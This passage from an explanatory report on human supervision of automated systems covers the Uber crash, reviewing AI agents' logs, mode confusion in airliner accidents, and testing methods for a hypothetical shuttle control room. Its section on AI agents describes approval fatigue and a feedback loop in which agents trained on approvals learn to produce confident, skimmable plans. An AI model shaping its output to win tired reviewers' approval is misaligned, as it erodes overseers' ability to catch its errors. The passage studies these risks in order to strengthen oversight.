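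Uber's decisions had made that failure more likely and more serious. Until autumn 2017, each vehicle carried a second person, who watched the system on a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber then removed the second person, which let it run more vehicles, and gave the driver a tablet that made note-taking easier. The driver had both jobs, and nobody else was there to spot a hazard or object to the driver's phone use. Proposals to reduce airliner crews raise a similar question. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

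A camera in the car recorded the operator, but managers seldom watched the video, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber could not say how many checks it had made, so the 18 cases don't show how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

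A safety case has to describe the operators that the company actually employs, even if this operator broke a clear rule and a more conscientious person would have coped. Uber could already measure how much its operators watched the road, and a few hours of randomly chosen video would have been better evidence of their attention than the rule.

After the crash, Uber put two people in each vehicle again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said the second person and the camera begin to address the failures of oversight. The camera should catch phone use, but it can't detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

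### Reviewing the work of AI agents

AI agents carry out long tasks by choosing and taking many steps, and their supervisors can have too much to read and too little to do at the same time. An agent may request approval for one harmless action after another while producing a log too long for anyone to read in full. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes the time available for review among the organisational conditions for effective oversight. It warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

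The size of the log matters because errors often start long before they become visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

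A human reviewer might have caught some of these errors, but the study doesn't show how many. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read each log in full, but left out seven logs of more than 200,000 characters because neither people nor models could read them in one pass. Reading 200,000 characters of plain prose would take more than two hours at an ordinary speed. A reviewer who needs 30 minutes for an average log can read 16 in an eight-hour day. A company whose agents produce 40 a day has to hire more reviewers, choose which logs to read or accept skimming.

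Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents also makes people worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Users who approve prompt after prompt stop reading them closely, which other researchers call approval fatigue. Over a longer period, people who leave the underlying work to agents lose the skill they need to judge the results, as in Bainbridge's irony. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward plans that are confident and easy to skim, which makes the next review worse.

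The evidence for fatigue and overreliance is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues ran no trials for their position paper, and some of the studies they cite concern people who wrote essays or consulted a chatbot, not people who supervised an agent for months. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect supervising an agent to be harder, but only repeated tests of the same supervisors over time could show whether their skills decline.

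### Rotation, practice and planted faults

People usually reply that companies can manage these problems. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the reviewer catches them. Older experiments offer some support for this.

Rotation has the longest record. In Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided the decline. The shuttle company could copy this, but supervisors would have to rebuild their picture of the fleet after each break, and Bainbridge's process operators needed at least a quarter of an hour to build a picture of their process. Rest also doesn't necessarily make a supervisor trust the automation less.

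Doing a task by hand can reduce people's trust in its automation. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people do an automated monitoring task by hand for 10 minutes in the middle of a simulated flight. After the automation resumed the task, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never done it by hand. This benefit was measured within a single experiment, so it is little evidence about skills that fade over years.

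The closest evidence on planted faults comes from visual search. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed far more targets when only 1% or 2% of images contained one than when half did. Several remedies failed, but after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback, people continued to catch more of the rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues attributed the misses at low prevalence to a shift in response bias rather than a loss of sensitivity, so such practice would probably also cause more needless hard stops on the shuttles.

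Planted faults also provide measurements. If the shuttle company plants two brake alerts a week, it will record about 100 responses a year, compared with two from real faults. By spreading the alerts across busy afternoons and empty mornings, it can replace the assumed failure rates of 2% and 10% with measured ones. The control system has to intercept the stop command during a test, so that no passengers fall, and abandon the test at once if a real fault occurs. Supervisors must also be unable to tell planted alerts from real ones, or they will learn to respond well only to the tests.

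The results hold only while the company keeps planting faults, because a supervisor who sees a brake alert every few weeks is more likely to expect one than a supervisor who sees one every few years. If the company stops the tests after a good year to save money, it removes one of the conditions that produced that year's results.

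## Knowing which mode the automation is in

A supervisor who hears the brake alert, recognises it and has attention to spare may still do nothing, because they think the shuttle is already stopping itself. Mode confusion is being wrong about which mode the automation is in, what that mode does, or what it leaves the supervisor to do.

Companies often offer evidence that supervisors can read the current mode off the screen, but the recovery claim also requires supervisors to predict what the automation will do next and know what they must do themselves. Someone can read the mode correctly without knowing either. For example, a driver may know that cruise control is on but not whether the car will brake for a parked lorry. The FAA's 2003 design standard says that people need an accurate mental model of an automated system, meaning a working idea of how it behaves, to monitor it effectively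 and predict its future states.

### How modes change

Most confusion arises around mode transitions, when the automation changes from one mode to another.

| Kind of transition | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | A person selects the new mode | A pilot tells the autopilot to descend |
| Automatic | The automation changes mode when it reaches a target or a limit | The autopilot levels off at the selected altitude |
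| Caused by a fault | A failure forces the change | The autopilot disconnects because the airspeed readings disagree |
| Partial | Some functions change and others carry on | The autopilot is off, but the system that controls engine power is still on |
| Refused | A person requests a mode and the automation stays in the old one | A car does not start lane centring because it cannot detect the lane markings |
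| Delayed | A selection takes effect later | A pilot sets an altitude that the autopilot will capture in five minutes |

In interviews and surveys for Sarter and Woods's *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, pilots reported being surprised by mode transitions they had not commanded. These happened when the aircraft reached a target or when the automation was protecting it. Commanded transitions can also be unsafe, because the person may be wrong about what the mode they selected will do.

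### What pilots and drivers understand

Nadine Sarter and David Woods followed their survey with a simulator experiment on how well pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that plans and flies an airliner's route. They published both in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993). Pilots became proficient in standard operations through training and airline flying. But even pilots with considerable experience had difficulty tracking what the system was doing in some situations and had gaps in their understanding of how it worked. A company that tested only standard operations would therefore have missed these gaps.

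Pilots also overlook the labels. On many Boeing aircraft, a green box appears for a few seconds around a mode label that has just changed. Boeing research reported in AeroSafety World (2008) found that pilots still miss 30–40% of these changes. It also found that some pilots wrongly assumed that all vertical navigation modes take their target altitude from the programmed flight plan. Those pilots could read every label correctly and still expect the aircraft to level off at the wrong altitude.

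The remedy depends on whether pilots fail to look at the mode labels or fail to understand them. Mumaw (2000) set out this question for a study of pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, and Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) reported that both happened. The 20 pilots often failed to check the modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes. At other times they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. A more conspicuous label would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

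Drivers, who get much less training, show a similar pattern. In a study published in 2020, Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, showed 80 people videos filmed from behind the wheel of a partly automated Mercedes. Half had received brief training on its display. Most people could tell when the car had adjusted its speed or detected a vehicle ahead. But most, trained or not, struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect. Training helped people notice that lane centring was inactive, though they often could not explain why.

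In a 2022 IIHS survey of regular users of partial automation, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems require the driver to supervise. Some of these drivers may have known the rule and ignored it, so their answers don't prove they believed the car could drive itself. The differences between brands also make it hard to apply a result from one system to another.

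### Asiana 214: an autothrottle on hold

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco too high. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The aircraft's autothrottle, which controls engine power, held the airspeed in only some of its modes. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) describes the mode changes.

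| What the pilot did | What he expected | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| Selected "flight level change" | A faster descent | Added power and began to climb, because he had just set the altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | The autothrottle would go on controlling the speed | Put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, which left the levers where they were |

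None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD, although the display highlighted it for 10 seconds. At 500 feet the speed was 137 knots, exactly on target, so a glance at it would have reassured them. But the engines were still at idle and the speed kept falling. According to *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the pilot flying took at least 24. They tried to abandon the landing when the aircraft was below 100 feet, which was too late. The tail hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

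Noticing the label might not have been enough. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and expected it to "wake up" and add power if the speed fell too low, which it did in some modes but not in HOLD. The autothrottle had also been in HOLD earlier in the approach, at 6,300 feet, but that was harmless because the autopilot was controlling the speed by raising and lowering the nose. After the pilot disconnected the autopilot, the same label meant that no automation was controlling the speed.

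The instructor also made a partial transition by switching off only the other pilot's flight director, which shows what pitch to fly. Switching off both flight directors together would have restored automatic speed control, according to the trade publication AIN.

Boeing could have exposed the misunderstanding with a prediction test before the 777 entered service in 1995. It could have asked airline pilots to repeat these steps in a simulator, paused the simulator while the speed was still on target, and asked what the engines would do when the speed fell below the target. Even a small test would probably have found wrong answers, because experts misunderstood the feature too. The ground instructor who taught the Asiana pilot had seen the autothrottle fail to hold speed three times and "still didn't understand it", according to FlightGlobal. The head of training at a large 777 operator told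 investigators that he didn't think the feature was widely known.

Something close to this test took place in 2010 on another aircraft, the Boeing 787. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn't Understand to Idle* (2013) reports that an FAA pilot was surprised when the 787 slowed in the same way during a test flight. Europe's aviation regulator called the logic an "inconsistency" and suggested changing it. Boeing kept the design because regulators had already certified the autothrottle and it had caused no problems in service, according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News.

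Boeing also defended the design on principle, with a retired 777 test pilot telling the NTSB's hearing that the company tries not to include features that override the pilot. A pilot who deliberately pulls the levers to idle might be alarmed if they moved forward again. But this pilot had not meant to give up speed protection, so leaving the levers at idle did not do what he intended. Another Boeing witness pointed out that pilots who are worried about the automation can quickly switch to flying by hand, but this helps only if they know something is wrong.

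Mode confusion was one of several causes of the crash. The NTSB's account, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, also cites the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed, with fatigue as a contributing factor. A pilot who understood HOLD mode might still have missed the falling speed, though he would have had a reason to watch it. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to require Boeing's training to demonstrate when the autothrottle gives no protection against low speed, and asked for a review of how the 777 controls airspeed. Pilots would have to be tested later to show whether they remember the demonstration.

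### Air France 447: protections that disappeared

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". These are two sets of rules for how the computers respond to the pilot's stick. In normal law, the computers prevent a stall, in which the wing loses lift, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law does not have this protection, so the pilots lost it just as they had to start flying by hand.

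The display showed a message about the change and the loss of protection. The pilot who was not flying read it aloud, but FlightGlobal notes that the pilots may not have understood its significance. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute while losing speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

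The pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which is true in normal law. Other explanations are plausible, including that he feared flying too fast or did not take in the warning among the other noise. Nobody can establish what he believed, but two features of the automation made the situation harder to understand.

The flight director's bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed and later came back by themselves, whereas the autopilot stayed off until someone pressed a button. The bars returned in a different mode and at one point directed a climb of 1,400 feet a minute instead of holding the cruising altitude. The crew never called out the mode change, and the pilot flying may have followed the bars.

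The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the right action, could make the readings valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the pilot appears to have responded by pulling the nose back up.

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous 15 months. But the exercise was set shortly after take-off, the aircraft stayed in normal law and no alarm sounded, so it could not test whether they understood alternate law. Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX similarly left out the fault's other effects.

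Before the aircraft entered service, testers could have run a better test by blocking the airspeed sensors in a simulated cruise, without warning the crew, and letting all the real messages appear. After ten seconds, they could have frozen the simulation and asked which protections remained and what would happen if the pilot held the stick back. Some pilots who answered correctly might still have pulled back when startled, so the testers would also have needed to let other crews fly on without a freeze. The misleading stall warning required a different test, in which engineers list the conditions that silence the warning and check whether the aircraft could still be in a stall under any of them.

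### Freezing a simulation and asking for a prediction

The standard method of this kind is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed for fighter cockpits in the 1980s. Testers stop a simulation at unpredictable moments and blank the screens. Participants answer questions about what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and then the simulation resumes. The testers compare the answers with the simulator's record.

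For the shuttles, the questions might be:

| Question | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|
| Which mode is shuttle four in? | The supervisor knows the label |
| If you do nothing, what will it do in the next ten seconds? | The supervisor can predict its behaviour |
| What would make it stop by itself? | The supervisor knows the transitions |
| What do you have to do now? | The supervisor knows what the automation has left to them |

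The company can cover rare situations more quickly, at dozens an hour, by showing supervisors recordings that end just before a transition and asking what comes next. However, the supervisors have nothing else to do while they answer, so the results show what they know under the best conditions.

Another method is to compare what a supervisor expects the automation to do with the software's transition table, which lists the result of every event in every mode. A table for four modes and six events has 24 entries. The tester describes each combination, writes down the result the supervisor expects and marks where it differs from the table.

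The total score is a poor summary of this comparison. A supervisor who gets 23 of the 24 entries right scores 96%, but if the one error is expecting a shuttle with failed brakes to stop by itself, the supervisor has missed the entry the recovery claim depends on. The company should mark in advance which entries need a person to act, and report the results for those entries separately.

### Checking the mode logic itself

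Some mode confusion is built into the design, and engineers can look for it without testing participants. They list every state of the automation, including hidden details such as which sensor it is using, and group the states that look the same on the screen. They then check whether the same event can lead to different behaviour, or require a different action from the supervisor, within any group. If it can, even a supervisor who reads the screen perfectly cannot tell what will happen next or what to do.

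Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the crash of a Boeing 737-800 near Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. The aircraft's display used one label for two kinds of autothrottle behaviour. The crew would have expected one of them during the approach, but the other was in effect. One of the two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, had failed. The crew knew this but did not realise that the autothrottle was using the faulty readings. The autothrottle reduced power too far, and the aircraft stalled.

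A computer can search a much larger set of states than a person can. In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), John Rushby modelled both the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner and a simple version of what pilots believe about it. A program then searched for sequences of events after which the two models differed. Pilots expected the aircraft to level off at the altitude they had set. But when the autopilot began to level off, it cancelled the instruction to capture that altitude. If the pilot adjusted the rate of climb during those few seconds, the aircraft kept climbing. The program found this sequence, which had already surprised real crews.

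These checks depend on the engineers' model, so if the model represents two altimeters as one, the checks cannot show what happens when the altimeters disagree. Rushby's method also needs a reasonable guess about what pilots believe, so interviews and prediction tests are useful beforehand. Neither kind of check can estimate how often people will be confused, and a company still needs trials to support a failure rate.

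### Four modes for the shuttles

Suppose each shuttle has four modes.

| Mode | What the shuttle does | What it leaves to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Follows its route and brakes for obstacles | Stopping it after a brake fault |
| Guided | Follows a path that the supervisor has drawn, at walking pace | Choosing a safe path, and stopping it after a brake fault |
| Self-stop | Comes to a halt using its normal brakes | Checking that it halts |
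| Held | Applies the emergency brake and stays where it is | Deciding when it can move again |

These are the main transitions:

| From | To | Cause | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Guided | The supervisor draws a path round an obstruction | Commanded |
| Guided | Driving | The shuttle reaches the end of the path | Automatic |
| Driving or guided | Self-stop | The radio link has been down for five seconds | Caused by a fault, and delayed |
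| Driving, guided or self-stop | Held | The supervisor presses stop | Commanded |
| Self-stop | Held | The shuttle comes to rest | Automatic |
| Held | Driving | The supervisor releases the shuttle, but it stays put if a door is open | Commanded, and sometimes refused |

This table omits brake faults because they do not change the mode. After a brake fault, the shuttle stays in driving or guided mode but cuts the power to its motor. The supervisor's screen then shows a large "Slowing" banner, as it does during a self-stop. In a self-stop the shuttle is braking, but after a brake fault it is only coasting and may not slow down at all on a hill.

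A formal check that compared whole screens would pass this design, because the brake alert and the mode name in the corner differ between the two cases. The design would fail if the engineers compared only the banner, which may be all that a busy supervisor looks at.

The company now freezes a simulation 200 times during brake faults. The supervisors name the mode correctly every time, but in 2 cases they wrongly think the vehicle is already stopping itself. The prediction question therefore gives an error rate of 1%, which a test of labels alone would not have detected.

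That is exactly the company's allowance for this premise. It is also a rough estimate, since the 95% confidence interval for 2 errors in 200 runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If both errors came from the 20 cases in which another shuttle had just completed a self-stop, the error rate in that situation is 10%. A radio failure that stops several shuttles in a row could therefore make this error much more common just when the control room is busy.

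A supervisor who answers wrongly may still recover from the failure. Some who think the shuttle is stopping itself will press stop anyway, to be safe, and others will notice their mistake in time. But with 20 seconds available, the company should not count on either without testing it. Changing the banner to "Brakes failed: press stop" would be cheap, and the company could then repeat the test.

### Does asking change the answer?

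One objection to probing is that it changes what people pay attention to. After two or three questions about modes, supervisors will start watching the mode display, and the test will overstate their awareness of the mode in service. Blanking the screens may understate it, because supervisors have to answer from memory, whereas at work they could look at the display.

In Endsley's air-combat simulations, pilots who experienced up to three freezes of up to two minutes each performed no differently from pilots who had none. This is good evidence that a short interruption does little harm. It is less relevant to the shuttle company's problem, which is that repeated questions about one rare fault can teach supervisors to expect it. The company can reduce this effect by hiding the mode questions among many others, about passengers, routes and batteries, and by freezing the simulation at ordinary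 moments too. It could also ask each supervisor only once, but with five supervisors it would get only five answers.

Another method leaves the screen visible and measures how long people take to answer. It relies less on memory, and the response time matters because even a correct answer can come late. A supervisor who takes 6 seconds to work out that a shuttle is not stopping itself has used almost a third of the time available. The questions can still draw people's attention to the mode.

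The company can also watch what supervisors do instead of asking them questions. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 2007) tested whether airline crews flying simulated landing approaches detected an error in the autopilot's mode. For the shuttles, the company could stage a brake fault just after a self-stop and see whether the supervisor presses stop. This tests the recovery claim more directly than questions do, but it does not show why someone failed. A supervisor who does nothing may be confused about the mode, busy with a passenger or slow to react. Eye tracking can rule out some explanations by showing whether the supervisor looked at the mode name, but it cannot show whether they understood it.

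The methods work best together, with the unprobed trials first. Suppose supervisors fail to stop the shuttle in 8 of 100 staged faults before anyone has asked them about modes, and then answer only 2 of 200 probes wrongly. Some of the 8 failures may have had causes other than mode confusion, which the company can check by interviewing the supervisors. But the probes may also have taught the supervisors which fault to watch for, so the company should not use the 1% error rate in its safety case until it has explained why it is lower than the 8% failure rate.

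## Tabletop exercises, rehearsals and service records

Staging a hundred brake faults takes a realistic simulation and weeks of supervisors' time. The shuttle company can find some weaknesses much earlier and more cheaply by having the right people talk through a fault together. Once the shuttles are in service, it can also learn from the responses it records every day. ONR lists six ways of collecting data about a human action, and the table shows how each applies to the emergency stop.

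| Source of evidence | What the shuttle company might do |
|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through the fault using drawings and procedures |
| Physical or virtual model | Try the steps on a mock-up of the desk and screens |
| Walkthrough | Go through the steps at the real control desk |
| Trials, drills and exercises | Stage brake faults in a simulator or on a real shuttle |
| Operational experience | Study logs and incident reports from its own shuttles and similar ones |
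| Integrated system validation | Test the finished equipment, procedures and trained staff together |

ONR expects a company to use the most realistic practicable method. Its rule is that realism should match the action, so high-hazard decommissioning work may need trials in a highly realistic simulation. On the shuttles, reopening a closed camera view is routine and matters little, so a walkthrough is probably enough. The emergency stop needs realistic trials, even though it looks just as simple, because it is rarely used and the whole recovery claim depends on it.

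A company will usually use several of these methods in turn. ONR accepts that an early safety case may rest on many assumptions, as long as the company records them and later replaces them with evidence. For example, the company might assume in a tabletop exercise that the brake alert appears within one second of the fault, and would then have to confirm that timing with a test on a real shuttle.

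### Breaking the task into steps

All these methods start from a task analysis, which describes what the supervisor has to do. Analysts divide the task into steps and record what prompts each step, how it could go wrong and how the supervisor could still recover.

| Step | Cue | Possible error | Means of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | Sound and red message | Misses it while talking to a passenger | The sound repeats after 4 seconds |
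| Identify the shuttle | Number in the message | Reads "four" as "five" | The camera view shows the wrong street |
| Check that the fault is real | Camera view | Trusts a frozen image | None |
| Decide to stop | Alert and camera view | Thinks the shuttle is already stopping | The speed reading does not fall |
| Press stop | Control beside the shuttle's number | Stops the wrong shuttle | The screen shows which shuttle is held |
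| Confirm the stop | Mode changes to "held" | Turns away too early | The alert continues until the shuttle halts |

"None" in the table marks the frozen camera image, which also raises no alert. The company could fix this by showing the image's age on the screen.

The other recoveries all take time. A supervisor who stops the wrong shuttle after 8 seconds, and needs 8 more to notice the mistake and stop the right one, finishes in 16 seconds. If the first press comes after 13 seconds, the same correction ends at 21 seconds, which is too late. ONR warns inspectors about a related mistake in slower tasks, where a company assumes that people will correct an error just because they have more time. The company has to identify what would prompt the correction, such as a new alarm or a handover to the next shift.

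ONR also wants the analysis to cover violations, which are deliberate but not malicious departures from a rule. A supervisor who has seen hundreds of false brake alerts might dismiss the next one without checking the camera, or turn the sound down at night. Neither habit appears in the written procedure, so the analyst has to watch supervisors at work and ask about their shortcuts.

The analysis also covers failures that share a cause. Suppose the company asks a shift manager to back up the supervisor, and each alone would miss 1 fault in 20. If their failures were independent, both would miss 1 fault in 400. But they look at the same screen, so a frozen image would mislead them both. If the manager misses half of the faults that the supervisor misses, the pair will miss 1 in 40.

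### A tabletop exercise for the brake fault

ONR wants designers, operators, fault analysts and human-factors specialists to contribute to this kind of work. For the brake fault, the company could invite two supervisors from different shifts, the engineers responsible for the brakes and the control-room software, a fault analyst, and a technician who attends to shuttles on the road. A human-factors specialist would run the exercise while a colleague takes notes. The supervisors' managers should probably not attend, because people tend to give the answer in the manual when their boss is listening.

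The specialist writes a script around one particular fault and reveals it a little at a time. The supervisors have not seen it beforehand.

| Moment | What the specialist reveals | Question for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | Shuttle four is in guided mode, going downhill past roadworks with a technician beside it. A brake line is leaking. | Could anyone know yet? |
| The alert | A printout of the screen with the brake alert on it | What happens now, and who does it? |
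| 5 seconds later | The camera view looks normal, but the image has frozen | How would you find out? |
| 10 seconds later | The supervisor has pressed stop, but the screen does not confirm it | Who else can stop the shuttle? |
| After the stop | The shuttle is blocking a junction and a passenger wants to get out | Who may open the doors or move the shuttle? |

At each stage, everyone writes down an answer before anyone speaks, so that the most senior person does not decide the answer for the group. The note-taker records what each person would do, what information they relied on, which part of the procedure they used and who they thought was in charge. Every disagreement or unanswered question goes on a list, with a named person to resolve it and a date.

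In this case, the software engineer confirms that no alert appears if a shuttle fails to carry out a stop command. The supervisors expect the technician to press the stop button on the side of the shuttle, while the technician expects the control room to stop it. The procedure also tells the supervisor to phone the duty engineer before ordering an emergency stop, which leaves too little of the 20 seconds to do anything else. The company can act on any of these findings without a large sample.

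Confusion about authority can persist for years, even in a well-studied system. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which instructs pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew had followed a TCAS instruction to descend. The other had received a TCAS instruction to climb but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, later reviewed the international rules. Its *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011) points out that one rule required pilots to follow TCAS while others let them use their own judgement, and that the second crew's actions could reasonably count as permitted. The rules still conflicted in 2008. Pilots and controllers could have found the conflict in a tabletop exercise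 by asking what a crew should do when TCAS and a controller give opposing instructions.

A tabletop exercise cannot measure how often supervisors notice an alert, how quickly they respond or how busy they are, because participants are expecting a fault and may spend half an hour discussing events that would take 20 seconds. If supervisors say they would press stop at once, their answers show what they intend to do but cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

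A walkthrough at the real desk adds some physical detail. The supervisor points to the display and reaches for the control at each step while an analyst asks questions. They may find that the camera view opens on top of the stop control, or that the afternoon sun makes the screen hard to read. Timing the walkthrough is useful mainly if the result is too slow. If the claimed response time is 20 seconds, a fully prepared supervisor who needs 25 has disproved the claim, but one who needs 12 has not shown that a surprised colleague would respond in time.

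### Rehearsing a whole shift

An operational rehearsal tests both the supervisor's action and the working arrangements around it. For two weeks before opening, the shuttle company could run its full timetable on the real route with staff as passengers. The five supervisors would work their normal rota, including nights and shift handovers, with the radios, phones and procedures they will use in service.

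Handovers deserve particular attention because a single-shift trial doesn't include them. At the end of a shift, a supervisor might forget to mention that shuttle two is still in guided mode. The next supervisor would then start with a mistaken understanding of the fleet's status, even if both had done well in earlier tests.

The company adds unannounced drills, in which a test program raises a brake alert on a shuttle carrying no one but an attendant, who has a separate brake. The company picks the times at random, includes some soon after a handover and leaves some shifts without drills. Supervisors will talk to each other about the drills, so the company should also vary the fault and the shuttle.

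The company should write down what counts as a pass before the first drill. For example:

- The stop command reaches the correct shuttle within 20 seconds of the alert.
- The supervisor does not stop any other shuttle.
- Each handover mentions every shuttle that is not in driving mode.
- A drill is invalid only if the test equipment fails, and the company reports every invalid drill.

Without such rules, a manager may leave out a 23-second response because the supervisor seemed new or the radio unusually slow. Both may be true, but the shuttles will also have new supervisors and slow radios in service.

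A rehearsal can include only a few drills, so it is better at finding problems than at supporting a failure rate. Supervisors who fail on 1 demand in 10, twice the rate the company claims, would still have a 28% chance of passing 12 drills in a row.

### Running beside the old system

Before a company replaces a system, it can run the new one alongside the old one, which stays in control. This is called shadow running. If the shuttle company were testing new control-room software, for example, a second supervisor at a separate desk would see live data from the fleet and respond as if in charge, but the new software would not send any commands to the shuttles.

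The company can then compare the two desks to learn how many false alerts the new software raises in real traffic, whether it misses anything the old software detected, and how much routine work it creates. These would be hard to predict from a simulation, because engineers would have to guess what real passengers and road users do.

Shadow running is less informative about recovery. The second supervisor knows that a mistake will not hurt anyone. When that supervisor orders a stop, the shuttle carries on, so what happens next no longer fits the order. With two brake faults a year, a month of shadow running has only about a 15% chance of including one, so the company would have to feed recorded or simulated faults into the second desk.

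TCAS went into use in stages. According to EUROCONTROL, computer models could not conclusively show that the system would behave correctly in real operation. That evidence came from flight trials, a limited number of installations in operational use, and later monitoring of routine flights. Engineers amended the specifications to correct the deficiencies found at each stage.

### Why service records miss failures

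Service records come from people doing their ordinary work, so they can reveal errors that nobody thought to include in a trial, and they cover tired staff, bad weather and years of habit. ONR values them for these insights but advises caution if a company uses them alone to show that an action is adequate or to choose a human error probability, because people may under-report failures.

A failure with no consequences is easy to overlook. The person who notices it is often the one who made the mistake, and may not report it for fear of blame or because they are too busy to fill in a form. Suppose the shuttles produce 3,650 door alerts a year and supervisors have one minute to answer each. The control system's log shows 146 late answers, or 4%, but supervisors reported only 11 of them. An analyst who relied on the reports would estimate a failure rate of 0.3%.

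Trends in reports can be just as misleading. In a safety bulletin, EUROCONTROL recorded 19.7% fewer reports of TCAS instructions in 2011 than in 2010, while a database kept by IATA, the airlines' trade association, showed an increase. EUROCONTROL said it needed more analysis to explain the difference. A fall in reports can mean safer flying, less traffic or less reporting by pilots.

Automatic logs avoid much of this problem, but they contain only what the equipment detects. If a brake weakens without raising an alert, the log will not show that the supervisor missed it. The company also has to log every demand, including those the supervisor handled successfully, because 3 late stops in 10 demands is a much worse record than 3 in 300.

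### Pilots' responses to TCAS

TCAS offers a rare chance to compare the response assumed in a safety study with what pilots did in service. Its designers expected a pilot to react within 5 seconds and then accelerate the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g.

*Final report on the safety of ACAS II* (Raynaud and Arino, 2006) checked this expectation against onboard recordings of about 80 TCAS instructions from four European airlines. Pilots responded to about 90% of the instructions that required a change, and on average they came close to the standard response. Raynaud and Arino then simulated encounters in Europe's high-altitude airspace, with 10% of pilots not responding. TCAS reduced the risk of collision to 1.7% of the risk without it.

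This result depended heavily on how many pilots responded. When 20% did not respond, the remaining risk almost tripled, to 4.9%. How they responded mattered far less. When Raynaud and Arino replaced the recorded range of responses with the standard one, the remaining risk changed only from 1.7% to 1.8%.

Eighty recordings is a small sample for such an important number. If 8 pilots in 80 did not respond, the 95% confidence interval for the share of non-responders runs from about 4% to 19%, so the sample barely rules out the case in which the risk triples. The airlines may not have been typical either. In about 60 usable recordings from the early 1990s, pilots visibly reacted less than half the time. Raynaud and Arino thought the improvement most likely came from pilots' greater knowledge of the system.

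Radar provides a broader sample because it does not depend on pilots filing reports or airlines handing over recordings. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of radar data from busy European airspace to examine 1,176 instructions that lasted at least 8 seconds. Pilots correctly followed only 38% of the instructions that could be assessed, on a strict test that required the aircraft to have reached the right vertical speed after 8 seconds.

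The strict test fails some pilots who do exactly what the designers expected. An aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds at 0.25 g to reach the required descent of 1,500 feet per minute, so a pilot who takes 5 seconds to react gets there after 8.1 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a more lenient test, which gives credit to pilots who are changing vertical speed quickly enough even if they have not yet reached the required rate. The last column of the table combines their results for climb and descend instructions.

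| Response after 8 seconds (lenient test) | All assessed instructions | "Climb" and "descend" only |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 55% | 31% |
| Right direction but too weak | 31% | 39% |
| Stronger than required | 4% | 3% |
| No detectable response | 9% | 23% |
| Wrong direction | 1% | 3% |

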